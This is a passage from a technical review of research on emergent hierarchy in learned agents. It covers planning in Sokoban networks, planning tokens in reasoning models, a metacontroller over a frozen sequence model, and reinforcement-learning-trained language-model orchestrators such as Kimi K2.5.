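The choice closest to a controller's in Sokoban is which box to push next, or which target to fill. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for both in a similar network, using difficult levels. They scored each probe's predictions and then measured how often changing the activations changed the agent's action as intended. The last column counts an intervention as successful if any of the alternatives they tried worked:

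| What the probe decodes | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Successful interventions, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 13.2 |

The network's activity predicted the next box fairly well, but changing this information in the network rarely changed the agent's actions. Changing a controller's signal should have had a much larger effect. The agent seems to rely mainly on the boxes' routes, from which an observer can work out the next box.

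This is only weak evidence against a hidden controller, because the interventions may have been too limited. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations only at the square of the relevant box, target or agent, which left contradictory information elsewhere. Their result for the agent's direction was also poor, although Bush and colleagues had reliably redirected the agent on simpler levels.

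#### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a way to read the plan without probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number per square. In many of them, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6% drop in the rate of solved levels, while erasing the other 37 caused a 10.5% drop. The larger number of plan channels does not explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still caused a 41.3% drop.

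The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form. Short-term channels mainly hold moves due within about ten steps, and long-term channels hold later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first box has passed. The activation then moves to a short-term channel.

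Nobody programmed the network to divide near moves from distant ones, and the main findings also held in four other networks trained from different starting weights. But the design gave the network repeated computation and a grid that matches the board, and both suit this way of planning. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent layers, though they say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

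#### Plans are not sub-policies

A Sokoban plan that reaches 50 steps ahead differs from an option that lasts 50 steps. The plan lists moves for one board, while a sub-policy gives an action for every state it may encounter and can be useful on many boards. The network also doesn't hand control to a sub-policy for a time, since it can revise its plan at every step.

The agent uses the same procedure to extend and prune routes on every level. When the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board. But this procedure produces plans, whereas a sub-policy produces behaviour directly.

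The two groups also disagree about whether the network chooses between complete plans. Bush and colleagues saw the network abandon bad routes, and they compare its method to a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it calculated the value of each plan and picked the best, though they had low confidence in this negative result. Choosing among whole plans would be more like what a controller does, but the evidence so far fits a network that keeps improving a single plan.

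### Planning phrases in language models

Language models write out much of their reasoning, so researchers can look for levels of hierarchy in the text itself. In reinforcement learning, these models are usually flat agents. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the reward typically comes only at the end, for example for a correct answer.

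Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that this training brings out two levels anyway. *Planning tokens* guide the solution, as in "let's try a different approach", and *execution tokens* carry it out, as in "so we add 5 to both sides".

#### Sorting the tokens

The researchers labeled the tokens automatically. They extracted every sequence of three to five words from a large collection of correct solutions. A separate language model converted each sequence into a vector that reflected its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar sequences. The researchers then counted how many solutions contained a sequence from each group and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Any token inside a sequence from these groups counts as planning, and all other tokens count as execution.

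The idea is that a phrase such as "let's consider the case" appears in solutions to many problems, whereas a particular calculation does not. Removing 30% of the phrases at random left the main trends unchanged, so the results did not depend much on the exact list. However, the method selects phrases because they recur across problems, so it cannot provide independent evidence that reusable planning steps emerged.

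#### Two phases of training

Wang and colleagues followed eight text and vision-language models from the Qwen, Llama and MiMo families, with roughly four to eight billion parameters. Early in training, the models' uncertainty about execution tokens usually fell sharply and then levelled off. After that, the models improved as their planning phrases became more varied. The researchers measured this variety by entropy, which the termination critic also uses for the states where an option ends. A model that uses one type of phrase 70% of the time and three others 10% each has an entropy of about 0.94, compared with about 1.39 if it uses all four equally. Variety rose steadily in the Qwen models and began to rise later in the Llama model. Accuracy and solution length rose with it. In some stronger models, the early phase of falling uncertainty was short or absent, perhaps because they could already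 calculate reliably.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in failed solutions. Planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors, which fits the second phase. But in Qwen2.5-7B the other errors did not fall, which is surprising if training begins by improving execution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have improved at execution without this showing in its results, because a solution with a bad plan fails even if it is executed well.

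#### Giving planning tokens more weight

They then designed a training method called HICRA, which builds on GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models. As they describe it, GRPO has the model answer each question several times and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, the answer's reward minus the group's average. HICRA changes the advantage A of planning tokens to

A + α|A|

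with α set to 0.2. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so tokens in correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and those in wrong answers −0.25. For planning tokens, HICRA changes these to 0.90 and −0.20, which strengthens the encouragement and weakens the discouragement.

HICRA therefore favours planning phrases even when they make no difference. If a phrase appears once in each of the eight answers, its advantages add up to zero under GRPO but to 2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20 = 0.6 under HICRA. HICRA is an aid in the same sense as a diversity reward, because it pushes the model towards behaviour the designers consider useful.

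The table shows accuracy in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024, a hard school competition, and the easier MATH-500:

| Model | AIME: before RL | AIME: GRPO | AIME: HICRA | MATH-500: GRPO | MATH-500: HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.4 | 68.5 | 73.1 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.4 | 24.9 | 31.0 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 3.5 | 16.3 | 18.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
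| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

HICRA usually beat GRPO, but some of the gains are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first model's 4.6-point gain is between one and two problems. The Llama model did worse with HICRA on two of six benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier training recipe called ORZ tied HICRA on four of the six and beat it on another.

For comparison, the researchers encouraged randomness in all tokens of Qwen2.5-7B. This made the model's answers longer but not consistently more accurate, so the benefit of HICRA does not seem to come from extra randomness alone.

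#### Structure inherited from human text

The models may have had this hierarchy before reinforcement learning began, because they had already been trained on huge numbers of solutions in which people announce a strategy, carry it out, check the result and change course. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, describing reinforcement learning as rediscovering and using a layer of strategy that the model learned in earlier training. On this account, the reward changes how often and how well a model uses planning phrases, but it does not create the division between planning and execution. The coffee network is a close parallel because it also learned from sequences that people had organised into subtasks.

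The variety could also have risen simply because solutions became longer during training, which left room for more kinds of phrase. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing solutions of equal length, or by training a model whose earlier training data contained few such phrases.

It is also unclear whether the planning phrases control what follows. HICRA shows that giving them more weight in training can help, but it does not test their effect within a solution. A closer match to the Sokoban experiments would replace "let's try a different approach" with "let's check this result" halfway through a solution and measure whether the next several lines of work change to match. The words might still only accompany a decision the model had already made in its activations, so researchers would have to intervene on those too.

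## A controller learned over a frozen sequence model

A network built without a controller may still contain something that a controller could use. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tested this at Google in three stages:

| Stage | What learns | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A sequence model, which predicts an agent's next action | Recordings of skilled agents |
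| Discovery | A controller that steers the sequence model, which is now frozen | Cleaner recordings of the same kind |
| Reinforcement learning | A new policy that gives the controller's instructions, with everything else frozen | Reward for completing a new task |

The controller learned when to switch between sub-policies without being given their number or duration. This makes the study one of the most directly relevant to whether hierarchy emerges on its own, although the sub-policies were learned through imitation rather than from task reward.

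### Colours in a fixed order

The first environment is a 7 by 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, all placed at random each episode. A task is an order in which to visit the colours, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. The colours, numbered 0 to 7, always come in the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, and each pair is a subgoal.

The recordings cover 16 training tasks of three subgoals each, such as 0–1, 4–5, 2–3. The test task has six subgoals (0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3), and none of its transitions between subgoals occur in the training tasks. For example, 2–3 follows 0–1 in the test task, but only 4–5 or 6–7 follows 0–1 in training.

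In the second environment, a simulated ant has to walk to coloured squares by controlling its eight joints. Each of the four colours is a subgoal by itself. The training tasks have three subgoals, and the test task, 0–1–2–3, again contains only new transitions.

For the gridworld, the researchers calculated the shortest paths and recorded an agent following them. The ant's demonstrator learned to walk by reinforcement learning. An arrow in every square showed it the direction of the shortest route, and it received an additional reward for moving that way. It completed 80% of its attempts at the training tasks and 70% at the test task. The recordings contain observations and actions but no rewards or task labels.

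### Subgoals inside an action predictor

The sequence model for the gridworld is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with six layers. The ant's is a recurrent network. At each step the model receives the observations so far and predicts the next action and the next observation. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−ln p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ) − λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ)

where a stands for actions, o for observations, and λ is the weight on predicting observations. If the model gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, the first term is 0.69, and if it gave 0.9, the term is 0.11.

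The model has to infer the current subgoal from the path so far because it is not given the task. For example, when the agent turns away from green and towards red, red becomes more likely to be the subgoal. Good predictions depend on this inference, so it is unsurprising that the model's activations contain subgoals. Similarly, the memory of Han and colleagues' wheeled robot had to hold the next target.

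In the gridworld, Kobayashi and colleagues used linear probes to look for the subgoals in the network's activations. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with 25% for guessing. Perfect accuracy was impossible because the first few steps of a path often fit several subgoals. The probes became more confident in the correct subgoal as the agent got further along the path.

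They then tried to make the model pursue a chosen subgoal. The layers of the network share a list of 256 activations, called the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. Between two layers, the researchers inserted the change

e ← e + Ue

where e is the list of activations and U a matrix of learned weights. With a list of only two numbers, a matrix that adds half of the second number to the first would turn (1, 2) into (2, 2). They trained one matrix per subgoal, using the true subgoal labels for this experiment and keeping the sequence model frozen.

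When the matrices were switched on in the order of the test task, the frozen model completed the new sequence with a high success rate. Each matrix has to work for any layout of walls and colours, so it cannot contain the route. The later layers must turn an instruction like "go to blue" into suitable movements.

The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, although a probe can also read the subgoal from later layers. Too little processing probably remains after those layers to turn a changed subgoal into different actions. Longer pretraining generally made the matrices work better on the new task, which suggests that the ability came largely from the sequence model and not from the matrices.

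### The metacontroller

In the discovery stage, the researchers removed the labels. A second network, the *metacontroller*, had to work out what the subgoals were and when they changed. It reads the activations at the middle of the frozen model and does four things at each step:

1. An encoder proposes a code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers. It draws them from a normal distribution after setting the mean and variance.
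2. A switching unit produces a gate βₜ between 0 and 1.
3. The gate determines how much of the proposal replaces the current code.
4. A decoder converts the resulting code into a matrix U, which changes the activations as before.

The third step follows the formula

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

Here is how a code with a single number might develop over five steps:

| Step | Proposal z̃ | Gate β | New code z |
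|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.5 |

At steps 2 and 5 the gate is shut, so the code does not change, regardless of the encoder's proposal. At step 3 the gate is slightly open, and the code moves a tenth of the way to the proposal. In the options framework, the gate is the termination function, the code identifies the option, and the steered sequence model acts as the option's policy.

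#### Access to the future

During discovery, the encoder reads the whole recording, including what the agent does later. An agent heading for red may begin with the same steps as one heading for green, so an encoder given only past steps would often identify the subgoal too late to be useful.

The switching unit reads only the past and present, so it can still operate when the agent acts for itself and has no recording of the future. Knowing when to switch this way depends on the environment making the end of a subgoal easy to detect. Reaching a coloured square clearly marks that end, and Kobayashi and colleagues say they assumed the activations would reveal when to switch.

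#### A charge for information

An encoder that reads the future could simply put the next action into the code at every step. The predictions would be excellent, but the codes would not represent subgoals. To discourage this, the loss charges for the information in each proposal:

−ln p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, z₁…zₜ) + α D(N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the error in predicting the action. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution, with mean μ and variance Σ, and a standard normal distribution. The weight α sets the size of the charge. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

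½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A proposal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has no KL penalty, but it is pure noise. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 gives the decoder some information, at a KL penalty of about 2.3.

The loss does not penalise opening the gate, but the gate and the information penalty together favour codes that last. The encoder can make one informative proposal at a penalty of 2.3, then propose noise at no penalty for the next 19 steps while the gate holds the first proposal. Sending the same information afresh at all 20 steps would incur a penalty of about 46. The information penalty therefore partly acts as a deliberation cost, and Kobayashi and colleagues describe it as instrumental in producing switches that are rare and match the subgoals.

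### When the gate opens

In example runs from both environments, the gate stayed close to 0 while the demonstrator pursued one subgoal and jumped to nearly 1 when the subgoal changed, although nothing in the loss requires such extreme values. The researchers call the division of the ant's behaviour "essentially perfect", based on plotted examples and manual inspection of the switching patterns. They give no accuracy score to compare with other methods.

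They also tested whether a code has the same effect in new situations. They let the ant act on randomly drawn codes, noted which code was active when it reached a given colour, and inserted that code into runs with other layouts. Inserting a code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching the intended colour from 23% to 36%, sometimes by making the ant turn round. The success rate for going from colour 0 to colour 1, a transition that never occurs in the training tasks, rose from 10% to 24%.

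Changing the controller's choice therefore changes behaviour, but most attempts still failed. The codes came from random sampling, and some may have been active when the ant reached a colour by chance.

The sequence model formed usable subgoals even when it was pretrained on recordings of demonstrators who sometimes moved at random. But this randomness made the metacontroller worse at finding those subgoals, so the researchers removed the random moves from its recordings.

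#### Training both networks together

The most informative comparison is with a version in which the sequence model keeps learning alongside the metacontroller. The researchers trained both versions with many values of α and measured the prediction error and the amount of information in the codes.

With a frozen sequence model, prediction error dropped sharply at one point with only slightly more information, and at that point the switches matched the subgoals. Because the drop is so sharp, training reaches the same solution for a wide range of α. With joint training, this point disappeared. For most values of α, the gate opened only at the very start, which is the form of option collapse where one option runs for the whole episode.

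In the gridworld, both jointly trained networks started from random weights, so the sequence model was neither pretrained nor frozen. In the ant environment, the sequence model started from its pretrained weights and the switching still collapsed, so pretraining without freezing was not enough there.

Judging by the list of tasks, the collapse may happen because one code for a whole task needs less information than a separate code for each subgoal. A single code for a gridworld task has to pick out one of 16 possibilities, which takes ln 16, or about 2.8 units of information. Three codes that each pick out one of four subgoals, regardless of what came before, take 3 × ln 4, or about 4.2. The single code works only if the sequence model can learn to unpack it into three subgoals. A frozen model cannot learn to do this, but it already responds to instructions about the current subgoal. This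 is an idealised count, not a measurement. If this explanation is right, the penalty on information favours subgoals only when something prevents the lower level from adapting.

### Reinforcement learning over codes

In the last stage, the agent must learn the test task from a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. Kobayashi and colleagues first continued training the sequence model on individual actions, as developers do with language models. Their algorithm, like GRPO, compares each episode's reward with the average, so the agent learns nothing from a batch in which every episode fails.

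This happened almost all the time. The pretrained model had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing the sequence. It mostly reproduced familiar action sequences and did not try new combinations of subgoals. A network can therefore represent subgoals that ordinary reinforcement learning fails to exploit. But the agent had almost no successes to learn from, so this result does not show what it would have done on a new task it could sometimes complete by luck.

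The alternative, *internal RL*, treats the sequence model as part of the environment and trains only a new policy, which takes the encoder's place. This policy picks a code using only past and present activations. The frozen decoder and sequence model then control the agent until the gate passes a threshold, at which point the policy picks another code.

If each random code led to one of the four subgoals with equal probability and the gate always opened on time, six choices would complete the gridworld task once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts. Real codes are less reliable, but the example shows how much smaller the search becomes.

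Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, while none of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes:

| Method | What differs from internal RL | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RL on actions | No metacontroller | Almost no successes to learn from |
| Forced switching | The gate is always 1, in discovery and afterwards | Starts well but does not improve |
| Joint training | The sequence model was not frozen during discovery | Success stays near zero |
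| CompILE | A 2019 method for dividing recordings into segments, which reads raw observations instead of the model's activations | Success stays near zero |

The results are medians over 30 runs, from ten pretrained sequence models with three metacontrollers each. The ant's success rate is relative to its demonstrator's, which was 70%. For every method, the researchers chose the learning rate and discovery settings that gave the best median performance in reinforcement learning. They therefore used the reward on the test task to help select the metacontroller's settings, though not to train the codes.

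#### Why a new code at every step does not work

The agent with forced switching started with a high success rate compared with random actions. Random changes to the activations seem to be a good way to explore, even when each lasts only one step. But the agent could not learn a better policy from its early successes.

Suppose a successful gridworld episode takes 60 steps. With forced switching, the reward reinforces 60 codes, most of which made little difference to the outcome. With a working gate, it reinforces about six, each of which decided where the agent went next. If every choice adds an independent random error of the same size to the update, the total error grows with the square root of the number of choices. It is therefore about 7.7 times the error from one choice with forced switching, and about 2.4 times with a working gate.

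Kobayashi and colleagues give a related mathematical argument that compares choosing codes with choosing actions. In the simplest case, where one code lasts the whole episode, the policy's update is

R × ε × the gradient of μ

where μ is the code the policy would choose on average and ε the random deviation from it. Its variance does not grow with the number of steps. If the reward instead adjusts the policy through the probabilities of the individual actions, each action adds noise, and the variance grows with the length of the episode. The action-based update has an advantage too, since it contains more detail about how the code affected each action, but on long tasks the noise is likely to matter more.

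The agent learned only when its choices lasted for multiple steps, whereas in Liu and Jing's four-rooms experiment, stopping every option after one step hardly affected performance. Longer-lasting choices help more in this task because it is harder, with a single reward at the end of a long sequence.

However, the experiment changed two things at once, because the researchers also fixed the gate at 1 during discovery to give the metacontroller a fair chance to adapt. Without a gate that can hold a code, the encoder is under much less pressure to learn codes that represent subgoals. The codes may have been worse as well as shorter-lived. Keeping the original metacontroller and forcing a new choice at every step only during reinforcement learning would separate the two effects.

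### What emerged and what the design supplied

By the four tests of hierarchical structure, these sub-policies do well. They last for many steps and lead to different places, and changing the code can redirect the agent. They also pass the strict test of reuse, because a new policy solved an unfamiliar task while they stayed frozen. But the experiment used several aids:

| Aid | What it contributed | Evidence that it mattered |
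|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations made of subgoals | Skilled behaviour with parts that recur in different orders | All the experiments used them |
| Freezing | Keeps the sequence model responsive to one subgoal at a time | Joint training mostly led to a single switch |
| Gate | A way to hold a code | Reinforcement learning failed with the gate fixed open |
| Information charge | Makes one lasting code cheaper than many repeated ones | Switches matched the subgoals only for some values of α |
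| Access to the future | Identifies a subgoal from its first step | A theoretical argument about what the past can reveal |

During pretraining, the network developed an internal representation of the subgoals and the ability to pursue one on command, without subgoal labels or a reward for representing them. The metacontroller's design supplied the form of an option, with a code, a rule for holding it and a penalty that encouraged holding it. Training determined which subgoals the codes stand for and when to switch between them.

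The metacontroller received less help than many earlier systems. *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies* fixed the number of sub-policies and how long each one ran, while the metacontroller found both the subgoals and their timing. But it learned from recordings of behavior that was already hierarchical. The demonstrators repeatedly worked through the same few subgoals, and the ant demonstrators had learned to walk with a reward for heading in the right direction. The task reward was introduced only after the sub-policies had been learned.

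The experiment therefore shows that imitation can produce sub-policies that a controller can find and use, but it does not show that reward can produce them. A closer test of whether hierarchy develops unaided would be to pretrain the sequence model by reinforcement learning on the 16 tasks, without demonstrations, and then look for subgoals in the same way. Kobayashi and colleagues also warn that internal RL's large advantage comes from a controlled setting, and leave larger models and tasks to future work.

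### Follow-up work in 2026

Independent programmers have partly reproduced the discovery stage. According to the PyPI page for *metacontroller*, an open-source version of the method, one contributor obtained an interpretable division of behaviour in BabyAI, a different gridworld, and another has been adding the environment with the coloured cells. The page lists no success rates for internal RL. The software offers an optional loss that controls how often the gate opens. The original work did not use this loss, and a replication that relied on it would be weaker evidence that the gate's timing emerges without it.

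*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) presents HiSD, a related method that finds skills in richer environments. HiSD divides unlabelled recordings from Craftax and Minecraft, two games about gathering resources and making tools, into segments, then builds a hierarchy with several levels from recurring combinations of segments. The designer sets only a loose limit on the number of skills. HiSD produced deeper and more reusable hierarchies than CompILE, and agents that used its skills in later reinforcement learning learned considerably faster. This supports the idea that recordings of behaviour can reveal reusable skills at a larger scale. But HiSD relies on visual similarity and continuity over time, so it does not test whether an action predictor forms subgoals internally.

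The evidence from language models is more preliminary. *OLLM* (2026) adds a set of learned options to a language model and reports more accurate answers to mathematical problems. It leaves reinforcement learning over those options, the step where internal RL showed its advantage, to future work. *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action* (2025) trains a policy over learned codes. Like the metacontroller, it infers the codes from later text, but it also fine-tunes the language model to respond to them. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, training the controller and the sequence model together usually destroyed the subgoals. Comparing frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same language model would show whether that also happens at a larger scale.

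## Language-model orchestrators and their sub-agents

Several companies now offer systems in which one language model, the *orchestrator*, directs other model instances, called *sub-agents*. The orchestrator splits a task into parts and writes instructions for a sub-agent to carry out each one. Each sub-agent uses tools such as a search engine until it finishes its part, then sends back a report. Developers have begun to train some orchestrators by reinforcement learning, so researchers can use these systems to test whether a controller learns to use its sub-policies on realistic tasks.

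An orchestrator resembles a controller that chooses among options. If someone asks for the history of a company, the orchestrator takes one step to instruct a sub-agent, which searches and reads for perhaps 40 steps before the orchestrator chooses again. The orchestrator's decisions last for varying numbers of steps, as in a semi-Markov decision process. Its instructions also work like a manager's goals, except that they are in ordinary language and can describe almost any task.

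Orchestrators and their sub-agents differ from a controller and its options in three ways. A controller runs one option at a time, but an orchestrator can run dozens of sub-agents at once. An option usually acts on the same state that the controller observes, whereas a sub-agent has its own *context*, the text that a model can take into account. At first this context holds only the sub-agent's instructions, and the orchestrator later receives the sub-agent's report but not the steps behind it. Finally, the options in option-critic start with no skills, while a sub-agent is a language model that can already search, read and write code.

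These systems cannot show sub-policies emerging, because sub-agents last for many steps only as a result of software that lets them run until they finish, and they behave differently because they receive different instructions. Training can still determine whether and when the orchestrator delegates, and how it divides the work. This resembles a learned controller over a frozen sequence model, with written instructions in place of learned codes.

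### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

The most detailed public account comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released the model Kimi K2.5 in early 2026. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes how the model learned to direct a "swarm" of sub-agents. The orchestrator has one tool that creates a sub-agent with a name and a role, and another that assigns it a task. The orchestrator writes the roles itself instead of choosing from a list.

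Only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and training treats their reports as information from the environment, like a web page. One reason is that the final result is a poor measure of each sub-agent's work. Suppose two sub-agents return correct information, a third makes a mistake, and the final answer is wrong. Training all three on that result would penalize the two that did well. Similarly, the final answer may be correct even though a sub-agent made a mistake.

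The Kimi Team also wanted to avoid unstable training, a familiar problem when managers and workers learn together. With frozen sub-agents, an instruction has roughly the same effect throughout a stage of training. To save computation, the team started with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

#### Serial collapse

An orchestrator that can do the whole task itself may never learn to delegate. The Kimi Team calls this *serial collapse*. It resembles the form of option collapse in which one option runs for the whole episode.

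Suppose that early in training the orchestrator succeeds 40% of the time when it works alone and 20% of the time when it delegates, because it still divides tasks badly. The task reward then favours working alone, even if skilful delegation would eventually succeed 70% of the time. As the orchestrator delegates less, it also gets less practice at dividing tasks.

Moonshot's remedy is a reward with three terms:

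r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the orchestrator completed the task. The first, r_parallel, rewards it for launching sub-agents, which counters serial collapse. If this bonus were 0.3 in the example, delegating would earn 0.5 on average and working alone would earn 0.4, so the orchestrator would keep practising delegation.

However, the orchestrator could collect this bonus by launching many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, which the team calls *spurious parallelism*. The middle term, r_finish, therefore rewards the orchestrator when sub-agents complete their assignments. This discourages impossible or meaningless assignments, though a trivial one might still earn the reward. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fade to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator learns only from the task result.

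The bonus for launching sub-agents encourages the controller to use its sub-policies at all, whereas a deliberation cost makes options last longer.

#### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot also changed how it measures the length of an episode. It divides the episode into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator takes a step, which may launch a group of sub-agents that run in parallel. The number of *critical steps* is

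Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

where S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and max S_sub is the number taken by the slowest sub-agent in that stage.

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step alone, one to launch three sub-agents that need 12, 10 and 9 steps, and one to write the answer. The stages count as 1, 13 and 1 critical steps, because the second includes the launch and only the slowest sub-agent. The total is 15 critical steps, although the agents took 34 steps in all. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a 12-step task would raise the number of steps taken to 46 without changing the critical steps. Splitting the 12-step task into two six-step tasks instead would reduce the critical steps to 13, because the slowest sub-agent would then need 10 steps.

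During training and evaluation, Moonshot limits critical steps instead of total steps. A single agent would need about 33 steps to do the work in the first example, so a limit of 20 would prevent it from finishing but let the swarm finish. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes the measure as a way to "force parallel strategies to emerge".

The choice of training tasks also encourages parallel work. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel, but many require work that one agent can hardly finish within the limits. These tasks include searches across many independent sources, questions with several lines of reasoning, analyses of long documents and large batches of downloads. The report mentions fading out only the two bonuses, not the step limit or the choice of tasks.

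The instructions in Moonshot's tests were less neutral than the training prompts. The description of the tool for assigning tasks recommends launching several agents at once whenever possible. In one demonstration, K2.5 used 32 sub-agents to analyse 24 hours of video-game footage in 32 files, but its recorded reasoning refers to an instruction file that calls for parallel sub-agents when videos are large. The demonstration shows that the model can carry out such a plan, but not that it would have chosen the plan unprompted.

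#### What the swarm gained

The Kimi Team compared K2.5 working alone with K2.5 directing a swarm. BrowseComp asks for facts that take many steps to find on the web, and WideSearch asks for large collections of facts. The third set of tasks is Moonshot's own and favours parallel work:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's swarm tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

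The swarm was also faster. On WideSearch, it took from a third to less than a quarter of the single agent's time to reach a given level of quality, and its advantage grew as the quality target rose.

Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may come from having more room for text. In the comparison above, the single agent fails a question if it runs out of context. When it instead discards its history and continues, it scores 74.9, only 3.5 points behind the swarm. The swarm avoids running out of context by giving each sub-agent its own context and having it return only a report.

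The swarm can also do much more work in total. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator may take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100. The published results do not compare the swarm with several independent copies of K2.5 given the same total computation. That comparison would be useful because extra attempts can raise a score without any coordination, as spare policies did in the four rooms.

The scores compare two ways of running the same trained model, so they do not measure how much the training contributed. The training curves are more informative, because the average number of sub-agents running at once rose gradually along with accuracy, even as the bonuses were fading. Task reward may therefore be able to sustain delegation once the orchestrator has learned to delegate well, at least on tasks and under a step limit that favour delegation.

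But *Kimi K2.5* reports no run without the two bonuses, so it is unclear how often serial collapse would occur without them, or whether the step limit and the choice of tasks would be enough to prevent it. Training with both bonus weights at zero from the start, once with a limit on critical steps and once with a limit on total steps, would help separate these influences.

### Other ways of teaching delegation

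Other papers make different choices about what to reward, freeze and demonstrate. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian et al., 2025) trains an orchestrator called Puppeteer to choose from a fixed pool of agents. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen et al., 2026) uses imitation to teach a model to delegate web research. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie et al., 2026) uses imitation followed by reinforcement learning. *S3* (Jha, Faria et al., November 2026), a paper on teams of language models, has no orchestrator.

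| System | What learns | What is frozen | Reward | Demonstrations of teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Orchestrator | Sub-agents | Task result, plus two bonuses that fade | None described |
| Puppeteer | Orchestrator | Agents in the pool | Task result minus computing cost | None described |
| SearchSwarm | One model, in both roles | Nothing | None | Successful runs with delegation |
| Uno-Orchestra | Orchestrator | Worker models | Correctness and cost, with small bonuses for well-formed plans and similar steps | Successful runs by a stronger orchestrator |
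| s³ | All agents, which share one set of weights | Nothing | Team success minus a charge for text | Only for the search task |

#### Delegation that has to be demonstrated

Some models do not use sub-agents even when they have a tool for calling them and instructions that encourage its use. When Lan and colleagues tested this with Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained for web research, it never called a sub-agent.

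DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, benefited from the same tool without further training. On 200 BrowseComp questions, it scored 47.7 without sub-agents, 50.0 with only a basic description of the tool and 57.7 with the full instructions, which also made it delegate more often. Whether a model delegates when prompted therefore depends on the model, and its earlier training may already have taught it something similar to delegation.

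Lan and colleagues trained the smaller model to imitate recorded research runs in which models followed the full instructions. They kept only orchestrator runs with correct final answers. For some recordings, they paired a strong orchestrator with weaker sub-agents, because unreliable reports forced the orchestrator to divide the work more carefully and check the results.

After training, calls to sub-agents made up more than 70% of the orchestrator's tool use on BrowseComp, and its score on the full benchmark rose from 43.4 to 68.1. Part of this improvement did not depend on delegation. Without the sub-agent tool, the trained model still scored 52.0 on the set of 200 questions, compared with 43.5 for the original model. It had apparently also become better at breaking problems down and solving the parts itself.

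#### Rewards that discourage extra agents

Puppeteer's reward pushes the other way from Kimi's bonuses. At each step, its orchestrator picks an agent, which combines a language model with a set of tools and a way of reasoning, such as criticising or summarising. One of the available choices ends the task. The reward is the task result minus a charge at every step t:

λF log(1 + t/φ)

F reflects the amount of computation, φ is the maximum number of steps, and λ is 0.1. If F is 1, φ is 4 and the logarithm is natural, the total penalty is about 0.06 for two steps and 0.19 for four. Ignoring discounting, the net reward for a correct answer is then about 0.94 after two steps and 0.81 after four.

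With a pool of large models, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 0.69 to 0.77 during training, while the orchestrator used fewer agents per task. With small models, the average barely rose, from 0.627 to 0.632, and the number of agents stayed fairly stable. Dang and colleagues suggest that weaker agents need longer chains of reasoning to complete a task reliably.

The orchestrator also came to call a few agents repeatedly. In one example, an exchange between two agents was replaced by a single agent reasoning alone. This looks like option collapse, but it may be efficient if one capable agent can do the work.

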